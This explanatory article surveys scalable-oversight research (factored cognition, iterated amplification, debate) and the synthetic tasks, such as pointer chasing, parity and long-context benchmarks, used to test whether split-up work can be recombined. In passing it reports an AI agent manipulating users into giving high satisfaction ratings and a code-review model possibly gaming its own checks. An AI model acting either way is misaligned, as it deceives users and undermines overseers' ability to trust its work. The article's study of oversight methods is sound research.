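# Synthetic Tasks That Require Information from the Whole Input

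## Splitting hard questions among workers who see only part of the input

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and correcting them when they go wrong. In some proposals for it, many people or models each examine a small part of a large body of work, and someone combines their findings. To test whether this can work, researchers build synthetic tasks, which are artificial problems whose maker knows the exact answer and which nobody can solve by reading only a small part of the material. One example is a long table in which each entry gives the number of another entry, with the instruction to start at entry 14 and follow the numbers for twenty steps.

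### Work too large for one person to check

Training a machine learning system requires some way to tell good work from bad. This is often easy. A program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photograph's label fits. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a harder class of tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do the task nor take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system did it. Its examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

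Developers could wait a few years to see how the economy fares, but a system that has to wait years for feedback learns very slowly. They therefore tend to use a substitute they can measure immediately, and a system may learn to raise that measurement without doing the intended task. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI agent that maximizes users' reported satisfaction and ends up manipulating them into giving high ratings.

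Computer code is a present-day case. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observed that AI coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. By October 2025, the automated reviewer they had built at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. At fifteen minutes each, a human reviewer would need more than 25,000 hours for one day's changes. Automated review raises a worry because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model gaming its own checks.

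### Factored cognition

A different response, called factored cognition, is to split a hard question into mostly independent pieces that are small enough for a person to judge. Someone handles each piece with little context. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was presenting the project in talks by spring 2018.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of the project, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics that is entirely new to them, which is probably too little time. Suppose that during those minutes the person can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but it works so fast that the person gets its answer immediately. If every copy has a hundred assistants of its own, the tree contains 10,101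 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, though nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. Ought wants to know what such a tree could do with more levels, and which tasks, if any, it still couldn't do.

In its May 2018 talk, Ought described how real people could run such a process. Each participant gets one question and a page to work on, and nobody sees anyone else's page. Participants can write notes, send back an answer or pose sub-questions, which go to other participants. A budget limits how large the tree of questions can grow. A novel is too long to include in a question about it, so messages may include pointers, which are references to larger texts or data that the recipient can open when needed. For example, to add up a long list of numbers, one participant takes the first number, asks someone else for the sum of the rest, and adds the two.

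The isolation and short time limit matter for safety because no participant works long enough to build up a private line of reasoning. Anything one step contributes to the next must therefore appear in a message that an overseer can read. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems where they supervise only the final results.

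It is uncertain whether people can do demanding intellectual work this way. The factored cognition hypothesis is that repeatedly splitting complex cognitive tasks into self-contained pieces is enough to solve them. A piece is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the larger question. In the 2018 talk, Ought posed two open questions. The first is whether factored cognition can match what one person can do by working over a long time, for essentially all important tasks. The second is whether, if it can, a large enough tree would also outdo every other systematic way of solving problems.

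A tree of questions and answers can carry out any algorithm. The difficulty, according to Ought, is that participants who each see little and leave soon have to come up with the right algorithm together. Its example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that page has solved many easier exercises and picked up concepts and habits along the way, some of them hard to put into words. Participants with fifteen minutes each have none of this background and must write all of it down. Ought also came to stress that factored cognition is a research question, not a method for making AI safe, because a safety method would need to include a way to train a model on the results.

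### Workers, windows and the loss of information between them

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the job of defending a collection of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After further splitting, someone only has to judge whether a single line in a log file is suspicious. That person is a worker, the term for any person or model that handles one piece and sees only part of the input. The log line is the worker's window, the part of the input that one worker can see at once. The aggregator, which can be a person, a model or a rule as simple as addition, combines the partial answers into a final one. The ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the method being tested, which in this example is whether an intruder was in the network.

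Much of the difficulty lies in OpenAI's item about interaction, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that at 3:02 an employee's valid password opens a server, and at 3:04 a router sends a large file to an outside address. Either event alone is ordinary. One worker reads the server log, another reads the router log, and both report nothing unusual. The aggregator sees only their reports, so it has no reason to connect the two events. Neither worker made a mistake, but each had to decide what to report without knowing what the other had seen.

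### Iterated amplification and debate

In 2018, OpenAI researchers published two proposals that build on this kind of splitting. Paul Christiano, who was also on Ought's board, co-wrote both.

In iterated amplification, a human overseer answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model then trains to imitate those answers. The improved model replaces the old copies, the overseer can then answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the method to a recursive algorithm. People answer the easiest questions and show how to split a harder one and combine the results, and the model builds on this to answer progressively harder questions.

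*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called debate, in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. When the material is too large for the judge to read, the debaters reveal small parts of it. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

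Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how little a judge may need to see. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob, her opponent, points to that half. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty halvings. The total depends on every number in the range, yet the judge only does some addition and subtraction and checks one number. But Bob has to know at each step which half is wrong, so he has to survey the whole range instead of the judge.

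According to Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the sub-questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, whereas in debate, a debater with a position to defend does. Both methods require that the question can be split into pieces a person can judge. For amplification, OpenAI explicitly assumed that a person given a piece of the task can identify clear smaller components of it, and that a person can do very small instances of the task. Evans and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people can break down every task at every level of difficulty. The first amplification experiments could not test this assumption because a hand-written program split the questions.

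### Choosing a task to test splitting on

An experimenter can easily pick a task that doesn't test the assumption, such as finding a single fact. Suppose thirty workers each read ten pages of a 300-page company archive to find out when the company moved its head office, and one sentence on page 212 gives the year. One worker finds it, the other twenty-nine report nothing, and the aggregator copies the answer. The group gets full marks, but the result shows only that the workers can search an archive, because none of them had to combine pieces of information.

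Now suppose the question is whether the archive as a whole shows that the managers acted in good faith. Any worker's ten pages may contain evidence, and one worker's finding may change the meaning of another's, so the workers do have to combine what they find. But there is no agreed answer to score the group against. The experimenter can ask an expert to read everything, as Ought (2020) did in an experiment where people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. A film review is short enough for that, but splitting would be most useful when the material is too large for any one person to read, and then such an expert is hard to find.

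Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter creates the material and the answer together and can make the material any length. Most of these tasks belong to one of three families.

In one family of tasks, which researchers call pointer chasing, the reader follows a chain of references through a table. For example, if entry 14 points to entry 3, entry 3 to entry 27, entry 27 to entry 8, entry 8 to entry 19, and entry 19 to entry 6, a reader who starts at entry 14 arrives at entry 6 after five lookups. If five workers each hold one of the entries to be looked up, among hundreds of irrelevant ones, the worker with entry 27 cannot know that it matters until somebody has read entry 3.

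Other tasks require a count or some other total over the whole input. For example, three workers might each see four beads from a row of twelve: red, blue, red, green; then blue, blue, red, green; then green, red, blue, red. The workers report 2, 1 and 2 red beads, and the aggregator adds these to get 5. The workers can count in parallel, but a mistake by any one of them can make the total wrong.

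A puzzle maker can also divide the clues among several people. For example, a meeting will take place on one day from Monday to Friday. Ana knows that it is on Wednesday or later, Ben knows that it is not on Monday or Wednesday, and Chen knows that it is not on Friday. Ana and Ben together can narrow it down to Thursday or Friday, Ana and Chen to Wednesday or Thursday, and Ben and Chen to Tuesday or Thursday. All three together can narrow it down to Thursday. Because the maker chose the day first and then wrote clues to fit, it is certain that the answer is correct and that no two people can reach it without the third.

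Christiano and colleagues used tasks like these when they first tried amplification. Their toy problems included repeated lookups in a table and sums over many of a table's entries. Hardly anyone who oversees an AI system will need to know where a chain of numbers ends or how many beads are red, and critics complain that the structure of such tasks is contrived. How well does a group's performance on them predict whether splitting would work for the questions that overseers do need to answer?

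## What it means for an answer to depend on the whole input

An answer can depend on every item in the input even though a solver that skips most of them nearly always gets it right. A useful definition of dependence for building tests therefore has to account for guessing. The simplest case for working out such a definition is a yes-or-no question about a string of n random bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

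### When a single bit matters

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, call a bit pivotal for a string if flipping only that bit changes the answer. A bit's influence is the fraction of strings for which it is pivotal.

A bit's influence determines how often a worker who has read every other bit can answer correctly. The worker can work out the answer unless the missing bit is pivotal, in which case they can only guess, with an even chance of being right. If the influence is I, the worker is right with probability 1 − I/2.

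Parity is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer for every string, so each bit has an influence of 1. Someone who has read 999 of 1,000 bits is right 50% of the time, the same as someone who has read none. Only parity and its opposite (whether the number of 1s is even) give every bit an influence of 1, because if every flip changes the answer, the answer for the string of all 0s determines the answer for every other string.

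OR asks whether the string contains at least one 1. If all the bits are 0, each of them is pivotal, and a reader has to check the whole string to be certain of the answer. In the worst case, OR therefore depends on the whole input, as parity does. But worst-case dependence is a poor guide for building a test from random instances, because a bit is pivotal for OR only when all the others are 0, which gives it an influence of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With 20 bits, someone who answers "yes" without reading anything is wrong for one string in 1,048,576, and someone who reads from left to right finds a 1 after two bits on average.

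Majority, which asks whether an odd-length string has more 1s than 0s, lies between these extremes. Changing one bit changes the answer only if the other bits are evenly split. O'Donnell and Tan put the probability of this, called the bit's influence, at about √(2/(πn)). For 1,001 bits that is 2.5%, so a worker who misses one bit is still right 98.7% of the time.

Many natural questions depend on the whole input no more strongly than majority does. A question is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no", and O'Donnell and Tan show that no monotone question has a higher total influence than majority. Suppose an overseer asks a worker whether an archive shows misconduct. This question is monotone if each document either adds to the suspicion or doesn't. If the archive had 1,001 documents that behaved like random bits, a worker missing one of them would on average be right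 at least 98.7% of the time. Real documents are neither independent nor equally weighty, and a single one can be decisive, but the calculation shows why a question that draws on a whole archive may still be easy to guess from most of it.

### How far a partial reading gets a worker

A worker's window usually leaves out much more than one bit. This makes no difference for parity, since a single missing bit already forces the worker to guess. For majority, the success rate depends on the fraction q of the string that the worker reads.

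Each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1. A is the sum of the bits the worker has read, and S is the sum of the whole string. The worker's best guess is that S has the same sign as A. For a long string, both sums are approximately normal. Their covariance is qn, because the unread bits are independent of A, and their standard deviations are √(qn) and √n, so their correlation is √q.

Sheppard's formula, which O'Donnell and Tan prove with a short geometric argument, states that two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The worker is therefore right with probability

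1 − arccos(√q)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√q)/π.

A worker who reads a quarter of the string is right two thirds of the time, and one who reads half is right three quarters of the time. The first few bits help the most, since reading only 1% of the string makes the worker right 53% of the time. The last few also matter, since a worker who skips 1% is still wrong about 3% of the time. To be right 99% of the time, a worker must read about 99.9% of the string.

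Girard (2021), in *Riddler April 23, 2021*, calculated the same quantity for an election puzzle in which everyone votes at random and officials report 80% of the votes on election night. In a very large electorate, the trailing candidate wins with probability arctan(1/2)/π, or about 14.8%, so the election-night leader wins about 85% of the time. The formula above gives the same figure for q = 0.8, but it is only a limit for long strings. Girard's exact probability of a comeback, not counting final ties, is 8.4% with 100 voters and 14.7% with ten million.

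### Distributions and guessing rates

OR fails as a test because of which strings are used, and an experimenter can choose different ones. Suppose the generator, the program that produces the instances, makes half of the strings all 0s and puts a single 1 at a random position in each of the others. The same question is now a needle-in-a-haystack search. A worker who reads nothing is right half the time. A worker who reads a fraction q of each string finds the 1 in that fraction of the strings that have one, and otherwise does best to answer "no", so is right with probability 1/2 + q/2.

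The table gives the best possible success rates for strings of 1,001 bits.

| Question and strings | Reads nothing | Reads a quarter | Reads all but one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, random bits | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Majority, random bits | 50% | 67% | 98.7% |
| OR, random bits | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| OR, single 1 planted in half the strings | 50% | 62.5% | 99.95% |

A claim that no window suffices is thus incomplete until it specifies a distribution of inputs and a guessing rate, which is the success rate of someone who sees none of the input and always gives the most likely answer. The complete claim is that, for inputs from a given distribution, no worker who sees at most k items can beat the guessing rate by more than a margin δ. For parity, δ is zero for every k below n. For OR on random bits, δ is also practically zero, but only because the guessing rate is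 almost 100%. A good test needs both a small margin and a low guessing rate. A related measure, the globality degree, concerns how many items a solver must look at together to learn anything about the answer.

In the puzzle about the date of a meeting, any two of the three participants could narrow the date down to two days. If those days are equally likely, a pair that guesses is right half the time, compared with one time in five for someone who knows only that the meeting is on a weekday. An experimenter who scores only the final answer would count many of the pair's guesses as solutions.

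The form of the answer also affects how often a guess is right. If workers have to give the exact number of 1s in 1,001 random bits, instead of saying which digit is in the majority, a worker who has read nothing is right at most 2.5% of the time. Reading a quarter of the string raises this limit only to 2.9%.

### Length, scope, dispersion and depth

In a real document, unlike a string of random bits, most of the text may be irrelevant to the question, so two documents of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers were grouping tasks for language models by length alone, and proposed two further properties. Scope is the minimum amount of information a solver needs. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, which depends on how obscure it is, how much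 irrelevant text surrounds it and how rarely it is repeated.

Their example is the Wikipedia entry for New York City. Finding the city's population takes one short, easily found passage, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the syllables in the entry requires all of the text, but none of it is hard to find, so scope is high and dispersion is low. To say whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy, a reader must find at least two passages. Explaining why the city is prominent in the world involves both high scope and high dispersion.

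Goldman and colleagues deliberately left the two terms informal, and they acknowledge that their chart of existing benchmarks rests on their own judgement. They placed the tasks with the greatest scope, such as finding the most common words in a text, among the artificial tasks with low dispersion. *LongBench Pro*, a benchmark released in 2026, uses a coarse version of the same idea. It labels a task "Full" if the task requires evidence from several distant parts of a document and "Partial" if the task relies mainly on local passages.

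Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned scope and dispersion into numbers and added depth. Let L be the length of the input in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Let S be the number of tokens that contain evidence, and H the number from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

- scope = S / L
- dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)
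- depth = the number of steps on the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Dispersion in this sense is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It depends only on position, so obscure wording does not affect it.

Suppose the pointer table has 300 entries of ten tokens each, and a reader has to look up entries 14, 3, 27, 8 and 19 in that order. The evidence is 50 tokens out of 3,000, so the scope is 1.7%. The evidence spans 250 tokens, from entry 3 to entry 27, so the dispersion is 200/2,950, or about 7%. The depth is five. If ten workers hold thirty consecutive entries each, the first worker has all five entries and can answer alone.

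If the chain passes through entry 290 instead of entry 27, scope and depth stay the same, but dispersion rises to 96% and at least two workers have to cooperate. One entry can change dispersion this much because the formula uses only the outermost pieces of evidence. The formula is also undefined for tasks such as parity, where every token is evidence, because there is no irrelevant text and it divides zero by zero.

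A question's depth is easy to confuse with the number of facts it requires. Qin and colleagues use the example of asking which of two films came out first. Looking up the two release dates takes one level, because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing them adds a second. Finding the earliest of fifty films would take fifty lookups, but the depth would still be two.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a model can handle long inputs on some tasks but fail at shorter lengths when a task requires several dependent steps. One model found four planted facts perfectly in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, and its score for combining evidence across the text stayed at 90% or above. On a task with six dependent steps, however, its score had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A single score at one length would not show these differences. *ATLAS* (2026) adds that a score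 at 128,000 tokens cannot distinguish a model that stays reliable up to a million tokens from one that fails soon after 128,000.

### Measuring the four properties in natural texts

To test whether these properties predict failure, Qin and colleagues assembled LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. They began with 323,040 questions, kept only those about natural English texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and discarded any that a language model could answer without the text. Where a source did not mark the evidence, one model selected passages, and another had to answer correctly from those passages alone in all three attempts. Language models also reconstructed the steps from evidence to answer to measure the depth.

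The median text had 103,000 tokens, and the median scope was 0.66%. About 65% of the questions required at least two dependent steps. Four language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B) each answered every question three times. Qin and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the score changes with each property, holding the other three properties, the source and the language model constant. The table shows the estimated change in score when a property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source.

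| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

Longer texts also lowered scores more when the evidence was broad or scattered. From the shorter to the longer texts, scores fell by 1.13 points where dispersion was low and 2.01 where it was high, and by 0.75 points where scope was low and 1.64 where it was high. Qin and colleagues describe the decline with dispersed evidence as sharp, but it is less than one point larger than the decline at low dispersion. They found no clear evidence that depth changes the effect of length.

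Moderate demands combine to make questions harder. On the 164 questions that were above the median in scope, dispersion and depth, but extreme in none of them, scores were 5.4 points below the average for the same source and model. Scores fell furthest below that average, by 8.0 points, on questions with high dispersion and high depth, but 62% of these came from SciTrek, which requires counting and comparing across scientific articles. Among questions with high dispersion, scores were 6.7 points lower on the deepest than on the shallowest, but this gap shrank to 0.8 points when Qin and colleagues excluded SciTrek.

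These figures are associations, and Qin and colleagues do not present them as causal effects. Questions with a large scope may also be harder in ways that nobody measured. Scope and dispersion have a correlation of 0.55, so their effects are hard to separate. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger scope was associated with scores 1.55 points higher. The measurements are also rough. The marked evidence often includes more text than a solver needs, and a second annotating model assigned the same depth in only 65.6% of cases. Adding the other three properties to a prediction based on the source, the language model and the length reduced the error in predicting scores by just 0.58%.

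LURCH's median scope is below 1%, so it also provides little evidence about questions that require nearly all of the input. Synthetic tasks can fill both gaps. A generator can produce a question that requires the whole input, or move the same evidence around in a text of fixed length without changing the reasoning. Qin and colleagues themselves recommend experiments that vary the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning constant.

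### Length alone can lower accuracy

Such an experiment has to control for length, because a longer input can worsen a language model's performance even when the evidence stays together and is easy to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in school mathematics, general knowledge and programming that models usually solve, and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. In a fourth task, the model received the values of fifty variables and had to add three of them.

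In a separate test, a model had to recite the problem word for word, to show whether it could still find the evidence. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without an error, as many as with the short versions, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues replaced the irrelevant text, a collection of essays, with blank spaces in case it had distracted the model, but accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the evidence to the end, directly before the question. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so it could use only the evidence and the question, which remained far apart in position. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score for adding three variables dropped from 97% to 47%.

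Larger commercial models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length. When the researchers inserted blank spaces into school mathematics problems, Gemini's score rose, but GPT-4o's fell by 7 points. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so their claim of perfect retrieval is based only on two small open models.

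Irrelevant text still affects more recent models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad-level mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With the passage added, gpt-oss-120b also wrote only about half as much reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that, in other models, most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work. The models mentioned Shakespeare only briefly, to dismiss it as irrelevant.

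This complicates any comparison between one model that reads everything and a group of workers with small windows. The workers have shorter inputs, which may help them even if splitting the question does nothing useful. Du and colleagues found a gain of this kind with a single model, Mistral-7B, by having it copy out the evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh session without the long text. Its score in school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. To measure the effect of spread, an experimenter should compare inputs that have the same length and evidence but differ in whether the evidence is in one block or scattered.

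### How the work grows with the input

The effect of length on a task also depends on how much work each item requires. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), which introduces a way for a model to call itself on parts of a long input, classifies tasks by how the necessary work grows with input length.

- Constant: finding one planted sentence requires one piece of information, however much text surrounds it.
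- Linear: a question about how often each category occurs in a list, as in the OOLONG benchmark, requires the solver to classify nearly every entry. Twice as many entries mean twice as much work.
- Quadratic: a question about which pairs of entries meet a condition requires the solver to consider nearly every pair. For 1,000 entries there are 499,500 pairs, and for 2,000 there are 1,999,000.

OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, scored 44.0 out of 100 on the linear task with 131,000 tokens of input, but only 0.1 on the quadratic task with 32,000. The first score is the percentage of correct answers and the second measures how well a list of pairs matches the true list, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain. The input length a model can handle therefore depends on the task.

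The difference matters even more when workers divide the input. If ten workers split 1,000 entries evenly, together they see every entry, which is enough for a linear task, but only 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs, about 10%, lie within a single worker's window. An experimenter could cover every pair by giving each worker a different two of the ten 100-entry blocks, but this takes 45 workers with windows twice as large.

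A question about pairs does not always require this much, though. To find how many of the 66 pairs in the row of twelve beads have matching colours, the three workers only need to report how many beads of each colour they have. The totals are five red, four blue and three green, which gives 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 matching pairs. No worker or aggregator has to compare two beads, because the number of matching pairs depends only on the colour counts.

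### Needing every item and being hard to split

Parity is the clearest example of a question that needs every item but is still easy to split. To find the parity of 1,001 bits, eleven workers can take 91 bits each and report, in one bit, whether their share has an odd number of 1s. The aggregator then checks whether an odd number of workers said "yes". This gives the parity of the whole input, even though no worker can learn anything about it from their own share.

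Majority is almost as easy, provided that the workers report how many 1s they find. Suppose three workers have five bits each and find three 1s, three 1s and no 1s. If each worker reports only the majority digit in its window, 1 wins by two votes to one, which is the wrong answer. If they report their counts instead, the aggregator can add them up, find that only six of the fifteen bits are 1s, and correctly answer 0.

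Other questions need very few items but are hard to split. Two workers might each have a list of 1,000 names and need to find out whether any name appears on both. If one does, two entries out of 2,000 are enough to prove it. But neither worker can tell from their own list which name is shared, and a short summary of the list will generally leave it out. Computer scientists have proved lower bounds on how much workers must communicate in cases like this. The login and the file transfer in the network example posed the same problem.

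The answer in the pointer table task requires only five of the 300 entries, far fewer than the 1,001 bits that parity needs. The task is still hard because the lookups have to happen one after another, so adding workers does not speed them up.

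## Pointer chasing

When two workers each hold part of a pointer table, how much they must communicate to follow the chain depends heavily on how often they may exchange messages. Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced this two-worker version of pointer chasing in the early 1980s. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Papadimitriou and Sipser showed that, for a chain of two lookups, a single message must be exponentially longer than two messages sent in turn.

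### Two workers and two tables

The workers, Alice and Bob, each hold a table of n entries, and each entry is a number from 1 to n. The chain starts at entry 1 of Alice's table. The number there tells Bob which of his entries to read, the number he finds tells Alice which of hers to read, and so on for k lookups. In the version that Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, study, the answer is whether the last number is odd or even. If A and B are the two tables and p₀ = 1, then

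- pᵣ = A(pᵣ₋₁) when r is odd
- pᵣ = B(pᵣ₋₁) when r is even

and the answer is pₖ mod 2. Here is an example with eight entries per table.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's table | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob's table | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

For k = 4, Alice reads her entry 1 and sends Bob the number 6. Bob reads his entry 6 and replies with 3. Alice reads her entry 3 and sends 8, and Bob reads his entry 8 and announces 5, so the answer is "odd". If Alice's entry 1 had contained 2 instead of 6, the chain would have gone through 2, 7, 4 and 2, and the answer would have been "even". The two chains have no entry in common after the first lookup.

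Each message is one round, because the recipient cannot continue until it arrives. The last message announces the result, so an aggregator who reads only the messages also learns the answer. A number from 1 to 8 takes three bits, so the four messages total 12 bits. In general, k rounds use k log₂ n bits. With n = 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries per table and k = 8, the workers exchange 8 × 20 = 160 bits.

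Workers can hardly do better even with unlimited rounds. Fischer and colleagues proved that workers who may make occasional errors still need on the order of k log(n/k) bits. For the same n and k, this is 136, ignoring an unspecified constant factor.

### Speaking before knowing the question

The effect of losing a round is easiest to see with two lookups when Bob has to speak first. The answer depends on one of his entries, and only Alice knows which. Only whether that entry is odd or even matters, so Bob in effect holds n random bits, and his message must let Alice work out whichever bit she needs.

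In the lecture notes *Pointer Chasing*, Radhakrishnan and Mukhopadhyay (2011) derive how long such a message must be. A message of m bits carries at most m bits of information, which is divided among Bob's n bits because they are independent. For Alice to be right about a random position with probability p, the message must carry on average at least 1 − H(p) bits of information about each position, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that remains about a bit when a guess is right with probability p. The message therefore needs at least n(1 − H(p)) bits.

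With 1,048,576 entries, Bob has to send about 964,000 bits for Alice to be right 99% of the time, and about 86,000 for her to be right two thirds of the time. If Alice speaks first, she sends the 20-bit number of the entry she needs, and Bob replies with one bit.

Alice can shorten Bob's answer by sending only part of the entry's number. Each bit she sends can halve the part of the table that Bob has to describe. If she sends only the first ten bits, she narrows the entry down to a block of 1,024 entries, and Bob can answer with 1,024 bits.

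### Why the problem persists in longer chains

In a longer chain, the workers cannot make up for a bad start later with only a little communication if they follow fixed rules and must be right for every pair of tables. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof of this that removes one round at a time, a technique known as round elimination.

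Suppose Bob speaks first and sends t bits. At least a fraction 1/2ᵗ of his possible tables lead to the most common message. A short message can reveal only a few entries. As long as the total communication stays within n/8 bits, at least three quarters of Bob's entries remain open, meaning that no value of any such entry is much more likely than it was at the start.

Bob chose his message without knowing Alice's first pointer, which could still lead almost anywhere. At least half the time, it leads to an entry that his message did not determine. The proof continues from one such case, in which the workers face the same problem with one fewer lookup, one fewer round, and their roles reversed. It is Alice's turn to send a message, and the next entry they need is in Bob's table, which she cannot see.

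Repeating this step uses up all the rounds. One worker must then state a property of an open entry in the other's table without receiving another message, so it will be wrong for some tables. A protocol that is always right must therefore use more than n/8 bits.

### The price of one round

Theorists usually state the restriction in one of two ways. Either Alice starts and the workers have only k − 1 rounds, or Bob starts and they have k rounds. The second is slightly looser, because Bob can send an empty message and leave k − 1 rounds that begin with Alice.

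Nisan and Wigderson (1993) showed in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* that removing one round can exponentially increase the communication needed, even if the workers can make random choices. Yehudayoff (2016) improved their bound for random tables in *Pointer chasing via triangular discrimination*, using a different measure of how much each message reveals about the next pointer. Mao and colleagues later removed a subtracted term that had weakened this bound for long chains.

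The table compares these results with Viola's. "Always" means that fixed rules must give the right answer for every pair of tables, and "two thirds" means that they must give it for at least two thirds of random pairs. In the rows with "order of", the proofs do not determine a constant factor, and the last column omits it.

| Result | Must be right | Rounds | Minimum number of bits | n = 2²⁰, k = 8 |
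|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Wigderson | Always | k, Bob first | Order of n − k log n | 1,048,416 |
| Nisan and Wigderson | Two thirds | k, Bob first | Order of n/k² − k log n | 16,224 |
| Yehudayoff | Two thirds | k, Bob first | n/(1000k) − k log n | Below zero |
| Mao and colleagues | Two thirds | k − 1, Alice first | Order of n/k + k | 131,080 |
| Viola | Always | k, Bob first | n/8 | 131,072 |

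Mao and colleagues' bound is thus of the order of 131,000 bits, compared with 160 for workers who have all eight rounds. The bound omits a constant, which could make the true minimum considerably smaller. Yehudayoff gives a constant, but the formula here yields 131 − 160, which is negative and so proves nothing. With 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, it yields about 134,000 bits, whereas eight full rounds would take 240. Viola's figure holds at the smaller size without these caveats, but it applies only to workers who must always be right, and it matches n/k here only because k is 8.

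Alice and Bob can also finish in seven rounds, using a simple method adapted from one that Mao and colleagues describe. Bob adds to his first message whether each of his entries is odd or even. They then follow the chain as usual, and once Alice announces the seventh pointer, anyone can look up the answer in Bob's list. This requires 1,048,716 bits, more than 6,500 times as many as the eight-round conversation.

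The missing round adds less communication as the chain gets longer, because the workers have more opportunities to skip ahead. In a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson, which Mao and colleagues summarise, the workers choose 10n/k positions at random and share their table entries there. About ten of the k lookups then fall on entries that both workers know, where the worker whose turn it is can continue without waiting for a reply. With 2²⁰ entries and 1,000 lookups, the protocol takes about 440,000 bits, compared with 20,000 for the full conversation. With 10,000 lookups, it takes about 242,000 bits, compared with 200,000.

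### Summaries and follow-up questions

Suppose an experimenter divides a long document among workers and passes one summary from each to an aggregator. Like Bob, each worker writes before anyone knows which entry will matter. If the document is a random table, the summaries have to reproduce much of it. If the aggregator can question the workers instead, it can ask for one entry, learn from the reply which entry to ask for next, and finish after k short exchanges.

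The limit matters more for larger tables. The 131,072 bits in Viola's bound are 16 kilobytes, about the length of a long magazine article, which a language model can easily read. But the bound grows in proportion to the table's size, whereas the communication needed to ask questions grows only with the logarithm of that size. For a large enough table, the summaries no longer fit in the aggregator's context window.

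Real documents also contain hints that random tables lack. A worker summarising a contract would probably mention the termination clause without being asked, because termination clauses often matter. The lower bounds do not indicate how well such guesses work.

Other tasks sometimes also require more follow-up questions than pointer chasing, where each answer determines what to ask next. In the earlier network example, nothing about the valid login prompted a question about the router, so the aggregator might have had to ask about every ordinary login.

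### Pointer doubling

A group of workers can finish in fewer steps by following every possible chain at once, a method called pointer doubling, although extra workers cannot speed up the lookups along a single chain. Each entry starts by pointing one step ahead. Every entry then replaces its pointer with that of the entry it points to, so it now points two steps ahead. Repeating this extends the pointers to four steps, then eight.

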